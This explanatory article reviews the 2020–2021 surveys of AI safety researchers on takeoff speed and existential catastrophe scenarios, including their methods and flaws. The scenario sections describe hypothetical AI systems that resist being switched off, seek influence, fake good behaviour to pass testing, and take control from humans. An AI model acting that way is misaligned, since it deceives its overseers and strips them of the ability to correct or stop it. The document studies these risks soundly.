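# Surveys of AI safety researchers on takeoff and catastrophe scenarios, 2020–2021

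## What were AI safety researchers disagreeing about in 2020?

AI safety researchers try to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. Some study the possibility that much more capable systems could one day escape human control and end civilisation or permanently cripple it. Few people worked on that possibility in 2020. That August, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett wrote to 135 prominent researchers for their *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021). Those researchers broadly agreed that the danger deserved study but disagreed about the form it would take, especially about whether a single machine would suddenly outstrip everyone else or many machines would gain power over years. The scenario survey, and a poll that Rob Bensinger ran in May 2021, were attempts to find out what they expected.

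The researchers feared an existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. A common version of this definition comes from the philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020), and Joe Carlsmith adopted it for his report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). The definition would exclude a war that killed a billion people but left the survivors able to rebuild, though it would probably include a rich and populous world in which humans had permanently lost any real say over what happened next.

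Most of the researchers worked at a handful of organisations. The oldest is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). According to Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone (2023), in *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 as the Singularity Institute to build safe advanced AI, and it later shifted its focus to the dangers of such AI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005 to study existential threats and other large questions about humanity's prospects. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) is a university group at Berkeley under the computer scientist Stuart Russell. OpenAI and DeepMind are companies that build advanced AI and also employ safety researchers. Open Philanthropy was a foundation that funded much of the field's work.

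### Fast and gradual takeoff

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. In a fast takeoff, capability jumps over days to months, in a world otherwise much like today's. In a gradual takeoff there is no such jump, and weaker AI has already changed the world by the time the strongest systems arrive.

Writers also call a gradual takeoff "slow" or "continuous", and "slow" can be confusing. The "slow" takeoff that people argued about in 2020 could be over in a few years, but Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) used the word only for a takeoff that lasts decades or centuries. Bostrom called a takeoff of months or years moderate and one of minutes to days fast, according to *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) by AI Impacts, a research group associated with Katja Grace that studies how AI might develop.

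How many AI systems end up in charge is a separate question from how fast takeoff happens. In a unipolar outcome one system dominates the world, and in a multipolar outcome many systems share power. A fast takeoff makes a unipolar outcome more likely, since a leader who jumps far ahead in a week leaves rivals no time to catch up. But a gradual takeoff could also lead to one, because a project with a one-year lead might pull away if a year by then brought as much progress as several decades do now.

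In February 2018, Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who worked at OpenAI in 2020, proposed an economic test for takeoff speed. He defined takeoff as slow if there is "a complete 4 year interval in which world output doubles" before the first one-year doubling. Likewise, there would be "an 8 year doubling before a 2 year doubling", and so on.

Under Christiano's test, a takeoff is slow if world output completes a four-year doubling before its first one-year doubling begins. Suppose output is 100 in January 2040. If it grows by about 19 per cent a year, it reaches 200 in January 2044. If it then rises to 250 in January 2045 and 500 in January 2046, the takeoff is slow, because the four-year doubling was complete before the one-year doubling began in January 2045. If output instead grows by 3 per cent a year to 113 in January 2044 and then doubles to 226 by January 2045, the takeoff is fast.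 Output has also more than doubled over the four years to January 2045, but those years include the one-year doubling. Growth of 19 per cent a year would itself be far outside anything on record for the world as a whole, so even a slow takeoff would be an upheaval.

AI Impacts looked for past periods in which economic output doubled without first having doubled over a period four times as long, and found two apparent cases. Output doubled in the 1,000 years between 4000 and 3000 BC, although it had never before doubled in as few as 4,000 years. Something similar probably happened between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of farming, but records for that period are sparse. A fast takeoff would therefore be very unusual but not wholly unprecedented, as far as estimates of Stone Age output can be trusted.

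A weakness of Christiano's test is that it measures AI only by its effect on the economy. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast*, a later post, describes a world in which AI improves gradually but hardly affects total output until it is close to transforming everything. The test would class this takeoff as fast despite the gradual progress.

### Three scenarios

The oldest detailed account of an AI catastrophe comes from Yudkowsky's essays and from *Superintelligence*. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at FHI, went through its steps in an interview, *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020). In this account, somebody builds an AI roughly as capable as a person. Its owners can run it on more computers to make it think faster, and it can improve its own code, each improvement making it better at finding the next. Soon it is far more capable than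 any person or any other AI. It also has some goal, and most goals a designer might choose turn out to be subtly wrong when a very competent agent pursues them. Bostrom's example is a machine with the task of making as many paperclips as possible. It has reason to seize resources, because it can turn them into paperclips, and to stop people from switching it off, because it would make fewer paperclips if they did.

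In the scenario Clarke and colleagues labelled "Superintelligence", a single AI with goals hostile to humanity quickly becomes capable of "complete world domination" and leaves a future with very little in it that humans value. Hostile goals need not involve malice. The hypothetical paperclip-making AI, for example, bears no ill will toward anyone. Clarke and colleagues later thought the label was a mistake, because Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* describes many scenarios and this is only the one most readers remember.

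Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) opens with a similar picture, in which a powerful and malicious AI surprises its creators and quickly gains a decisive advantage. Christiano called this the "stereotyped image" of AI catastrophe and thought failure would probably look different. He offered a two-part story instead, and each part became a scenario in the survey. Both parts involve many AI systems already at work across the economy and government.

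Part 1 of Christiano's account, which he called going out "with a whimper", is the scenario about easy-to-measure goals. Machine learning works by trial and error, so it does best at goals that people can measure quickly. Reducing reported crime, for example, is much easier to measure than preventing crime. As AI takes over more of the work, the measurable goals drift away from what people wanted. Companies raise profits by manipulating customers and capturing regulators, and police forces that rely on AI reduce complaints by creating a false sense of security. For a while people notice the problems and correct the measures, but eventually the system becomes too complex for humans to fix. A state that slows its use of AI falls behind economically and militarily. Meanwhile, many people are getting richer, and informed observers can reasonably disagree about whether anything has gone wrong.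 There may never be a moment when everyone sees that people have lost control.

Part 2 is Christiano's influence-seeking scenario. Training tries out a huge number of AI behaviours and keeps whichever ones score well. An AI that wanted influence for its own sake would score as well as one that simply wanted to do the job, because doing what the trainers reward is a good way to gain influence. Testing for good behaviour may make matters worse, since it rewards whichever system is best at looking well behaved. Christiano did not know how often training would produce influence-seeking systems. He worried that it might be often, because many different goals lead to influence-seeking while the intended goal is a narrow target. But developers change their systems step by step, and might get the goals roughly right before any system was clever enough to fake good behaviour. Overall, he still found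 it "very plausible" that influence-seeking would appear by default.

Such systems would at first be useful and look harmless. Some might fail visibly, as when an automated company takes its customers' money and disappears, and people would repair the damage. But society would gradually come to depend on automation so heavily that it could not recover if many systems failed together. Then a shock, perhaps a war or a serious cyberattack, would set off a cascade of failures, and the systems would no longer have a reason to cooperate. Christiano called this going out "with a bang", though he also allowed for a quieter version, in which military leaders one day give an order and nobody carries it out.

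The catastrophe in that story is sudden, but the AI progress leading up to it is gradual, and weaker systems have been running much of the world for years. Christiano also wrote that if takeoff were fast enough, his expectations would move towards the stereotyped image of AI catastrophe, with the same basic problems arising inside one laboratory instead of across the world.

### Why the older argument came under attack

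The disagreement about takeoff goes back at least to 2008, when the economist Robin Hanson argued with Yudkowsky about it. Christiano later took over the gradualist side from Hanson, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. His main argument in 2018 was that an extremely capable AI will be preceded by slightly less capable ones that will already transform the world. In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, he wrote that lots of people in AI safety held "strongly opposing views" and that he did not feel he understood them.

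The best-known evidence against Christiano's expectation of a smoother takeoff was human evolution. Humans and chimpanzees diverged only a few million years ago, and a modest change in the brain seems to have produced an enormous change in ability. Christiano replied that evolution did not select chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas engineers will try at every stage to make AI useful, so usefulness should rise more smoothly. Ngo criticised this reply in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, though doing so moved him only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff.

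The disagreement is clearest in Yudkowsky's reply to Christiano in September 2021 (Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021). Yudkowsky granted that there will always be some slightly weaker predecessor, but denied that a system with 95 per cent of the technology must have anything like 95 per cent of the effect. He argued that an AI that can hide most of its intentions from its operators will wait, while one that can hide all of them will act. He also argued that regulation and bureaucracy may keep weaker AI from changing the economy much. For example, designing a vaccine in an hour is of little use if design was never what delayed vaccines. The main disagreement was therefore whether nearly-as-good AI has nearly as large an effect on the world, and in 2020 nobody had seen the relevant systems.

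AI Impacts used the history of technology to judge whether AI progress was likely to jump suddenly. For *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI with a human-like breadth of ability), the group measured sudden advances by how many years of earlier progress they were worth. Computer chess, for example, jumped ahead by a little over five years in 2007. Jumps of more than ten years were rare, and the group had verified only about five. It then considered reasons AI might be an exception. On self-improvement, the central step in the older argument, it answered that feedback loops are common but very seldom run fast and far enough to dominate everything else. This argument relies on base rates, so it loses its force if AI really is unlike other technologies. AI Impacts called the arguments for a large jump unconvincing and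 the question open.

Garfinkel's doubts were broader. He saw little reason to expect one system to leap ahead of the others. AI had been taking over human tasks a few at a time, and by the time a single system could do everything a person can, other systems might already do most of it better. He thought people would then probably encounter small versions of the safety problems before the disastrous ones. He also questioned the inference from "most possible goals are harmful" to "the AI we build will probably have a harmful goal". He pointed out that most ways of arranging an aeroplane's windows leave at least one open, but nobody expects aeroplanes to fly like that, because the process that produces them selects against it. He still thought AI safety was well worth working on.

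### What did the specialists believe?

Hardly anyone had written out the newer arguments in full. Bostrom had spent more than a hundred pages on his version, but Garfinkel said many of the alternatives came down to "a couple of blog posts", and he would not have wanted millions of dollars or people's careers to depend on those alone. Ngo had sorted the arguments in a post called *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety*, but more kept appearing. One reader commented on *What failure looks like* with further possibilities, including propaganda so effective that it drives everyone more or less insane, and added that the stereotyped image of AI catastrophe was still quite plausible. Clarke and colleagues said they ran their survey because critics had damaged the original scenarios, the replacements existed mostly in informal posts, and it was no longer clear which scenarios experts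 found most plausible.

People in the field disagreed even about whether opinion had shifted. In *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*, a 2020 question-and-answer session, Garfinkel was "pretty confident" that average views had moved over the previous three years, away from sudden jumps and towards a wider range of worries. He thought Christiano's 2018 post had been influential. Rohin Shah, a researcher from CHAI, said this matched his experience. Another participant, who knew FHI well, doubted that many individuals had changed their minds. This participant thought newcomers had arrived who tended to agree with Christiano more than with MIRI, while the people already there mostly believed what they had believed in 2017. The same participant wrote that the spread of opinion within FHI alone was arguably extreme, and described sharing an office for months with people whose views seemed "really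 off" without ever talking to them about it.

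## Which catastrophe scenarios did researchers find most likely?

Researchers in the scenario survey did not single out any scenario as most likely. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett asked them to suppose that AI had led to an existential catastrophe, and to estimate how likely each of several causes was. The median estimate was between 10 and 12.5 per cent for each of five well-known scenarios, and 20 per cent for "other scenarios". Estimates varied widely between researchers, and most had little confidence in their own.

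### The sample and the question

Clarke and colleagues ran the survey online in August 2020 and published a summary of the results, *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, on 8 June 2021. They hoped it would help people choose which of the many scenarios to study, since working through even one in detail is slow. They also expected leading researchers' opinions to influence the rest of the field, so they wanted the full range of those opinions to be public.

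Of the 135 safety and governance researchers they wrote to, 75 replied, a response rate of 56 per cent. Some of the 135 worked independently. Others worked at MIRI, FHI, CHAI, AI Impacts or Open Philanthropy, or at one of these organisations:

- the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), at Cambridge
- the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy institute at Georgetown University
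- the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR)
- the Future of Life Institute (FLI)
- the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI)
- Mila, a machine learning institute in Montreal
- the Partnership on AI (PAI), a non-profit with technology companies among its members

The sample therefore included both technical researchers, who study how to build AI that does what people intend, and governance researchers, who study the laws, institutions and international politics around AI.

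None of the three organisers had run a survey like this before. Clarke described the process in *Lessons learned running the survey on AI existential risk*, a post from October 2021. They tested drafts in about ten calls, each with a volunteer who filled in the survey while thinking aloud. The most useful volunteers were people they would have liked as respondents, and there were too few of them to test for long. On advice, they had respondents pick probabilities from a list instead of typing them in, because people reason badly about very small probabilities.

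In the main question, Clarke and colleagues asked respondents to assume that an existential catastrophe due to AI had occurred, and to divide the probability among its possible causes. The answers are therefore conditional probabilities, meaning that they apply only if such a catastrophe happens. Clarke and colleagues counted a catastrophe as due to AI if humanity could have avoided it by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. This broad definition later caused some confusion.

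The scenario answers were conditional on AI causing a catastrophe, so they do not show how likely respondents thought a catastrophe was. An answer of 40 per cent for war, for example, meant that if AI did lead to a catastrophe, there was a 40 per cent chance that war would be the cause. A respondent who put the total risk from AI at 5 per cent would then put the risk from AI-related war at 2 per cent, while one who put the total risk at 50 per cent would put it at 20 per cent.

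Clarke and colleagues also asked respondents to give no estimate for any scenario they had thought about for less than an hour.

### The five scenarios

The "Superintelligence", influence-seeking and easy-to-measure goals scenarios all involve AI systems taking control of the future from people. In the survey, humans die out or permanently lose all influence over the future in Christiano's influence-seeking scenario, but permanently lose only "some influence" in his easy-to-measure goals scenario. Respondents were to count a catastrophe under easy-to-measure goals only if neither the "Superintelligence" nor the influence-seeking scenario had also happened.

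In the other two scenarios, people do the damage. One is a war between humans that AI makes worse. The immediate cause of the catastrophe is something people do deliberately, such as launching nuclear weapons, but it would not have happened without the advances in AI. The blogger Scott Alexander, who read the unpublished full paper, gave some examples in *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* on Astral Codex Ten. A country that gets a militarily valuable AI first might attack before others catch up, or its rivals might foresee this and strike first. AI might also undermine nuclear deterrence.

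The misuse scenario covers any other case in which somebody intentionally uses AI to cause a catastrophe. Alexander's examples include terrorists who use AI to invent a biological weapon and a dictatorship that uses it to predict and crush dissent forever. The dictatorship might kill few people but could still count as an existential catastrophe.

Clarke and colleagues chose these five scenarios because they had come up most in earlier discussions. Apart from "Superintelligence", almost all had drawn attention in the field only in the previous four years or so. The sixth option, "other scenarios", covered everything else.

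### What the respondents answered

The median probabilities ranged from 10 to 12.5 per cent for the five scenarios, and the median for "other scenarios" was 20 per cent. The means were higher, at 15 to 18 per cent for the five and 25 per cent for "other", because a minority of respondents gave very high answers. For every scenario, at least one respondent gave a probability of 70 per cent or more.

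*Existential Risks from AI: A Survey of Expert Opinion*, a preprint of the full paper, reported mean probabilities of 16 per cent for the "Superintelligence" scenario, 16 per cent for influence-seeking and 18 per cent for easy-to-measure goals. The mean total for these three scenarios was 49 per cent and the median was 50 per cent, so respondents on average thought about half of AI catastrophes would involve AI systems taking control. War and misuse together averaged 26 per cent, and "other" averaged 25 per cent.

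War and misuse each had a mean of at least 15 per cent, so together they should come to at least 30 per cent, but the combined figure is only 26 per cent. If everyone had answered every question, the sum of the means would equal the combined figure. The most likely explanation is the one-hour rule. The mean for a single scenario probably covers only the people who gave an estimate for it, while the combined figure counts a missing estimate as zero. If so, perhaps one respondent in five skipped war or misuse, while nearly everyone answered on the three AI-takeover scenarios, which would be unsurprising in a field that had spent most of its time on AI takeover.

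Few respondents thought all the scenarios were about equally likely. An even split across six options would give each about 17 per cent, but 96 per cent of respondents gave at least one scenario a probability of 10 per cent or less, 89 per cent did so for at least two, and 64 per cent for at least three. Clarke and colleagues took this to mean that most respondents thought at least one scenario quite unlikely.

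The 96 per cent is weak evidence of strong opinions, because it would include a person who gave 10 per cent to one scenario and 18 per cent to each of the other five options. The 64 per cent is better evidence. If a respondent's answers add up to 100 and three scenarios each get 10 per cent or less, the other three options must share at least 70 per cent. In addition, 51 per cent of respondents gave at least two scenarios 5 per cent or less, which is under a third of an even share.

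Respondents also disagreed about which scenarios were unlikely. A quarter gave the "Superintelligence" scenario 5 per cent or less, and another quarter gave it 20 per cent or more, an interquartile range of 15 points. The ranges for the other scenarios were between 15 and 31 points. Most of the disagreement about "Superintelligence" was between people who thought it a remote possibility and people who thought it one of several serious ones. Only a small minority thought it by far the most likely.

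### How similar medians can hide disagreement

Similar medians do not mean that individual researchers thought the scenarios were equally likely. In the table below, six invented respondents each consider a different scenario most likely. Each row adds up to 100 per cent.

| Respondent | "Superintelligence" | Influence-seeking | Easy-to-measure goals | War | Misuse | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
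| A | 50 | 15 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| B | 15 | 50 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 15 |
| C | 5 | 10 | 45 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| D | 5 | 5 | 10 | 50 | 15 | 15 |
| E | 10 | 5 | 5 | 15 | 45 | 20 |
| F | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 50 |
| **Median** | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| **Mean** | 16 | 16 | 14 | 16 | 15 | 23 |
| **Mean absolute deviation** | 11 | 11 | 10 | 11 | 10 | 9 |

The medians and means are close to those in the real survey. A thinks the "Superintelligence" scenario ten times as likely as war and D thinks the reverse, but the medians alone could suggest that the group had no strong views. The means don't show the disagreement either, because they would be the same if all six people had answered 16, 16, 14, 16, 15 and 23.

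The medians suggest that respondents gave different answers. If everyone had given the same answers, and those answers added up to 100, the medians would also add up to 100. They add up to 70 in the table and to between 70 and 82.5 in the real survey.

A more direct measure is the mean absolute deviation, the average distance between each person's answer and the group's mean. In the "Superintelligence" column of the table, the mean is about 16, and the six answers are 34, 1, 11, 11, 6 and 6 points away from it, which average about 11. In the real survey, the mean absolute deviation was 13 points for "Superintelligence" and ranged from 9 to 18 points across all six options. By this measure, the real respondents disagreed at least as much as the invented ones, whose answers were chosen to disagree.

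Clarke and colleagues also compared the results with a hypothetical case in which respondents split into six equal camps, each certain of a different option. One-sixth of respondents would then give a particular scenario 100 per cent and the rest would give it zero, so the mean would be about 17 per cent. The first group would be 83 points from the mean and everyone else 17 points from it, for an average distance of about 28 points. The survey's figures of 9 to 18 points are roughly a third to two-thirds of that, so respondents were far from agreement but also well short of this extreme split.

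### Camps, confidence and "other scenarios"

A researcher's estimate for one scenario would have been a poor guide to their other answers. Bensinger, who ran the risk poll, asked under the published summary whether researchers fell into two or three broader camps, in which, for example, people who feared one kind of AI takeover also feared the other kinds and thought little of war and misuse. Clarke replied with a list of correlations between pairs of scenarios and concluded that there were "only weak correlations between some scenarios".

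Clarke added that the correlations might have been stronger without the one-hour rule. Because the six answers had to add up to 100, a high answer for one option also left less for the others, which tends to make the correlations between pairs of options slightly negative even if nobody belongs to a camp. This effect would have partly hidden any tendency for people who worried about one kind of takeover to worry about another.

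The respondents were also unsure of their estimates. Clarke and colleagues asked them to rate their certainty from 0 to 6, where 0 meant they had picked their answers at random and 6 meant they were as certain as they would be about a fair die. The median was 2, so many respondents had given lopsided answers without much confidence in them. When one researcher answered 5 per cent and another 20 per cent, both may sometimes have been guessing, and an hour's conversation might have removed the difference. Each respondent gave one rating for the whole set of answers, so the survey does not show how often this happened.

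The high figure for "other scenarios" is harder to interpret. Some respondents described their scenarios, most of which had no public write-up. At least a few, however, were variations on the three AI-takeover scenarios already listed in the survey, which the respondents apparently thought did not fit their versions. If these variations are counted as AI takeover, it accounts for somewhat more than half of the total probability, though probably still closer to half than to three-quarters.

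Clarke and colleagues concluded that researchers should develop the neglected scenarios in more detail and look for new ones, since respondents thought them about as likely as the "Superintelligence" scenario, which had received far more attention. They acknowledged that people had already tried to clarify some of these questions and still disagreed, which might mean that progress is hard. But they thought so little work had been done that there was probably still plenty to gain.

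The day after publication, a reader added the survey's six medians to a public database of existential risk estimates. In 2023 another reader, Maxime Riche, matched the scenarios to fields of research and calculated that work to improve cooperation would be only about half as important as work on the hardest version of the alignment problem (getting AI to pursue the goals people intend). Clarke doubted that the survey could support this, because the respondents had been very uncertain, the scenarios overlapped, and one kind of work could reduce several risks at once. Better cooperation, for example, might make both war and AI takeover less likely. Riche answered that uncertainty was no reason to ignore the results unless somebody had more reliable figures. His reply is a fair defense of using the survey as a rough guide, but it does not answer the objection about overlap.

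### Two readings of the results

Scott Alexander summed up the result in Astral Codex Ten by writing that the winner was "Nobody in particular!" Alexander, who had access to the full paper, also reported a difference that the public summary omits. People who worked in government or policy were somewhat more concerned about war and misuse, while those on the technical side were somewhat more concerned that nobody would solve the alignment problem. He found the graphs hard to read, but thought the difference was about 10 per cent versus 15 per cent.

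This difference is large in relative terms, as Alexander noted, but small next to the variation among individuals. The average answer on the "Superintelligence" scenario was 13 points away from the mean, so a researcher's job would have explained only a little of their view. The cause of the difference is also unclear. People may go into the field that deals with what already worries them most, or they may come to worry about what they work on. Some of the difference could also be chance, since dividing 75 people by profession makes small groups.

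Another reason for caution is that Clarke and colleagues did not preregister the survey, meaning they did not decide in advance which patterns to look for. Clarke later wrote in *Lessons learned running the survey on AI existential risk* that this was a reason to be more sceptical of their conclusions, though not of the plain probability estimates. A researcher who compares enough groups after seeing the data will find some differences by luck. The contrast between policy and technical people could be one of these, but this problem does not affect the medians and means.

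Alexander was surprised that war and misuse had not come out ahead. He expected people to do terrible things with the help of AI before AI could do anything stranger on its own, even if the stranger predictions were entirely correct. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a wider panel of 272 experts ranked weapons and cyberattacks among the most important risks from AI, along with dangerous AI capabilities, the centralisation of power, and false information. But that study looked only at the five years to 2030, and an event could count as a catastrophe if it killed more than a million people or cost more than 100 billion dollars. Wars and terrorist attacks are far more likely to reach that threshold than to end civilisation. The scenario survey counted only existential catastrophes, which would exclude most wars.

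Rohin Shah, who wrote the Alignment Newsletter on AI safety, put more weight on the researchers' disagreement. In his reading, the researchers as a group rated all the scenarios about equally likely, though individuals thought some likelier than others. He saw the disagreement as another reason not to take Bensinger's poll on total risk too seriously.

Disagreement about causes does not always make an estimate of the total risk unreliable. Two mechanics can agree that an old car will break down within a year and disagree about which part will fail. But mechanics can draw on thousands of earlier breakdowns, and there is no record of AI catastrophes. Shah's point is also stronger if researchers reach the total by adding up their estimates for particular scenarios, because anyone who is wrong about the scenarios is then likely to be wrong about the total.

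### The unpublished paper

The full paper seems never to have been published. In June 2021 Clarke and colleagues wrote that they might publish the complete results later, and offered them to anyone who wrote in and explained what they wanted them for. Some readers received the preprint, including Alexander, who told his own readers that it was not public. The paper does not appear on the *Jonas Schuett* page of dblp, a computer science publication database, which was current to May 2024. Schuett has since changed his name to Jonas Freund, and the Centre for the Governance of AI's *Jonas Freund* page lists two later surveys but not this one.

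Clarke and colleagues promised respondents that nobody else would see the raw answers, so anyone who wants to reanalyse the survey has only summary statistics to work with. They also spent some time agreeing with respondents on which figures could be public. Clarke later found the promise frustrating, because the three researchers would have liked to bring in others to help with the analysis. There was also little to compare the answers with. When AI Impacts compiled *AI Risk Surveys* (2023), it knew of only one other survey of AI safety and governance specialists about the risks of advanced AI, Bensinger's.

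## What was wrong with the scenario question?

In *Lessons learned running the survey on AI existential risk*, Clarke concluded that respondents to the scenario survey probably interpreted the question differently, and blamed a lack of "conceptual precision". If a question asks whether one thing happened "because" of another, some people will count any contributing cause, while others will count only a cause without which the thing would not have happened. Clarke also warned that organisers may never notice such misunderstandings, because they combine the answers as if everyone had meant the same thing.

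### Overlapping scenarios

Several respondents told the organisers that the scenarios were not mutually exclusive, and Clarke agreed. The problem had already come up in testing, when the organisers would change the scenarios to suit one volunteer and the next would ask for the earlier version back. The final wording was a compromise. It ruled out some overlaps for the scenarios about easy-to-measure goals and misuse, but relied on the descriptions to separate the others.

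Some possible catastrophes fit more than one description. Suppose many influence-seeking AIs are running the economy when one of them improves very quickly and overpowers both the humans and the other AIs. This could be the "Superintelligence" scenario or the influence-seeking one, so two respondents who expected this same future could have divided their 100 points differently.

The name "Superintelligence", which the organisers regretted, made the scenarios harder to tell apart. Respondents who knew Bostrom's book well could have read the option more broadly than those who relied only on the survey's description. That description specified a single AI system, but Scott Alexander's summary in Astral Codex Ten has "one (or a few)". Alexander also allowed the influence-seeking scenario to involve just one very important AI, though the survey's wording had several. He was summarising the survey,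 not answering it, but he had read the full paper, and some respondents probably also blurred the distinction between one AI and several.

More careful definitions might not have helped much. Clarke doubted that any existing way of dividing up the possibilities would be acceptable to nearly all the respondents. The organisers had also planned to report which arguments had led people into the field, sorted into "general" and "specific". Some respondents disagreed with the distinction or misunderstood it, and the organisers could draw no clear conclusions from that part.

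### What was in "other"?

For *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, Samuel Martin had access to every description that respondents wrote for "other scenarios". Some described societies that automate their critical infrastructure and become fragile, or values and institutions that slowly erode. Others described AI systems that pursue the goals people gave them and cause harm nobody expected, which is very close to the easy-to-measure goals scenario already on the list.

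Martin also found descriptions of a world in which AI makes a bad social order permanent, and created a new category for totalitarianism partly to hold them. But one of Alexander's examples of misuse is a dictatorship that uses AI to crush dissent forever. Some respondents seem to have counted permanent dictatorship as misuse and others as "other", so neither figure can be taken as the probability of what its name suggests.

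Martin added up the medians for war, misuse and "other" and got a combined share of around 40 per cent. Using the means, which unlike the medians add up to 100, the combined share is 51 per cent.

### Too much AI or too little?

The survey defined a catastrophe due to AI as one that AI caused directly or one that would not have happened without AI as a risk factor. The definition also included cases where humanity survives but uses AI so badly that it falls permanently and drastically short of its potential.

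In the comments on *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, one reader described a case that the definition seemed to include by accident. In this case, nobody has built AGI by 2050, and a nuclear war that year ends civilisation, but an AGI with the right goals would have prevented the war. The organisers answered that they had meant to include such cases and should have said so in the instructions. A respondent, apparently Daniel Filan, remembered being unsure whether to count them. Schuett called the criticism justified, but guessed that most respondents had not thought of the problem and that it had not distorted the results much. He accepted that the respondent's comment was some evidence against this.

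Another commenter called it "a really bad conflation" to combine the risk of using too much AI with the risk of using too little. The organisers answered that humanity could avoid both kinds of catastrophe by making different decisions about AI. The commenter replied that the remedies are very different, since one might require stopping AI research and the other funding more of it. The organisers accepted this, but said they had only wanted to know what respondents thought would go wrong, and that somebody else could ask about remedies.

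This defence is reasonable, but the broad definition also affects the answers about what goes wrong. A nuclear war in a world without AGI fits only under "other", because the survey's war scenario requires that developments in AI made the war worse. Suppose two respondents both think there is a 6 per cent chance of an AI takeover, a 2 per cent chance that war or misuse of AI ends civilisation, and a 4 per cent chance of a disaster that better AI would have prevented. The one who leaves out the last kind has a total of 8 per cent and gives takeover 75 per cent of it. The one who includes it has a total of 12 per cent and gives takeover 50 per cent. Their answers differ by 25 points only because they interpret the question differently.

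### The one-hour rule

The organisers told respondents to skip any scenario they had thought about for less than an hour, presumably to keep out guesses. But people who take a danger seriously tend to spend longer thinking about it. Clarke's post on the survey's lessons warns of this selection effect in its advice on screening questions. The survey would have recorded a high estimate from a respondent who had worried about war for months, but none from a respondent who had dismissed it after twenty minutes' thought.

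Respondents who skipped a scenario also had to put its points on other scenarios. If those who skipped war or misuse had agreed with the other respondents, the two scenarios would have had at least 30 per cent together instead of 26, and the remaining scenarios correspondingly less. They were probably less worried about war and misuse than the other respondents were, so the best estimate is somewhere in between.

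A survey researcher from Rethink Priorities suggested in reply to Clarke's post that it can be better to collect everyone's answers and exclude people during the analysis. The organisers could have asked respondents for all six estimates and how long they had thought about each scenario, then checked whether the exclusion rule changed the results.

### How the list may have changed the answers

Even a list without overlaps can influence the answers. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes an experiment in which students imagined 100 cases of a car failing to start and estimated how many were due to each cause on a diagram called a fault tree. One group saw six named causes and "all other problems", and assigned 7.8 per cent to "other". Another group saw the same diagram without the starting system, the ignition system and mischief. Their "other" option included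 those three causes, so it should have risen to 46.8 per cent, but it only doubled. The students gave most of the missing probability to the causes they could still see. Professional mechanics with about 15 years' experience did almost as badly.

Psychologists call this pruning bias. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested several explanations and found that the main problem was availability, the tendency to judge causes by how easily they come to mind. Ambiguous categories could make the bias worse. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* found that people who knew more about the subject were less biased but still did not adjust fully for the missing causes.

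If this bias affected the respondents, the 20 or 25 per cent they gave "other" was too low for the scenarios nobody had listed. But "other" also included variants of listed scenarios, which raised the figure. Nobody knows which effect was larger.

The number of options also matters. In the car study, *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978, reprinted 2012), people judged a cause more important when the diagram showed it as two separate branches. The scenario survey similarly split AI takeover into three options. *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* (Fox and Clemen, 2005) offered a general explanation. People seem to start by dividing probability evenly among the options they see, and then adjust too little for what they know.

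The median total for the three takeover scenarios was 50 per cent, which is also what an even split over the survey's six options would give them. The match is suspicious, but it does not show that respondents split the points evenly, because individual answers were far from even.

The effect also seems to be weaker than the early experiments suggested. Ding and Feldman, in *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, repeated four of these experiments with 603 Americans. In one type of question, half the participants estimate the chance that next Sunday will be hotter than every other day of the week, which suggests two possibilities. The other half estimate the chance that the hottest day will be Sunday, which suggests seven. The two questions are equivalent, but people tend to give higher answers to the first. Ding and Feldman mostly confirmed the effect on probability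 estimates, including in a case where participants had some relevant information, but it was weaker than in the original experiments. They found no consistent support for it when participants chose between options instead of giving a probability.

How much this matters for the survey depends on how strongly the list of scenarios influenced respondents. Suppose each answer was 70 per cent the respondent's own view and 30 per cent an even split across the options, and that respondents on average believed takeover accounted for 49 per cent of the danger. They would have answered about 49 per cent, because three of the survey's six options were takeover scenarios and an even split gives those 50 per cent. If the organisers had merged the three into one, leaving four options, the same people would have answered about 42 per cent. On these assumptions the list did not inflate the takeover total,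 although a shorter list would have lowered it. But respondents with no views of their own would also have answered 50 per cent. The total of about half could therefore reflect considered opinions or no opinions, and the respondents' low confidence makes it harder to rule out the second. The organisers could have tested for this by giving different lists to randomly chosen halves of the sample, though with 75 respondents they would have detected only a large effect.

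### Can the shares set research priorities?

These faults affect anyone who uses the results. Riche, for example, calculated that cooperation is about half as important as the hardest alignment work by treating each scenario's share as a measure of the importance of the field that might prevent it. He said that his results stayed similar in a version of the model where some scenarios happen before others.

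This reasoning is partly right. The survey's shares are conditional on a catastrophe, but the ratio between any two of them doesn't depend on the total risk. If war is half as likely as takeover given a catastrophe, it is also half as likely overall.

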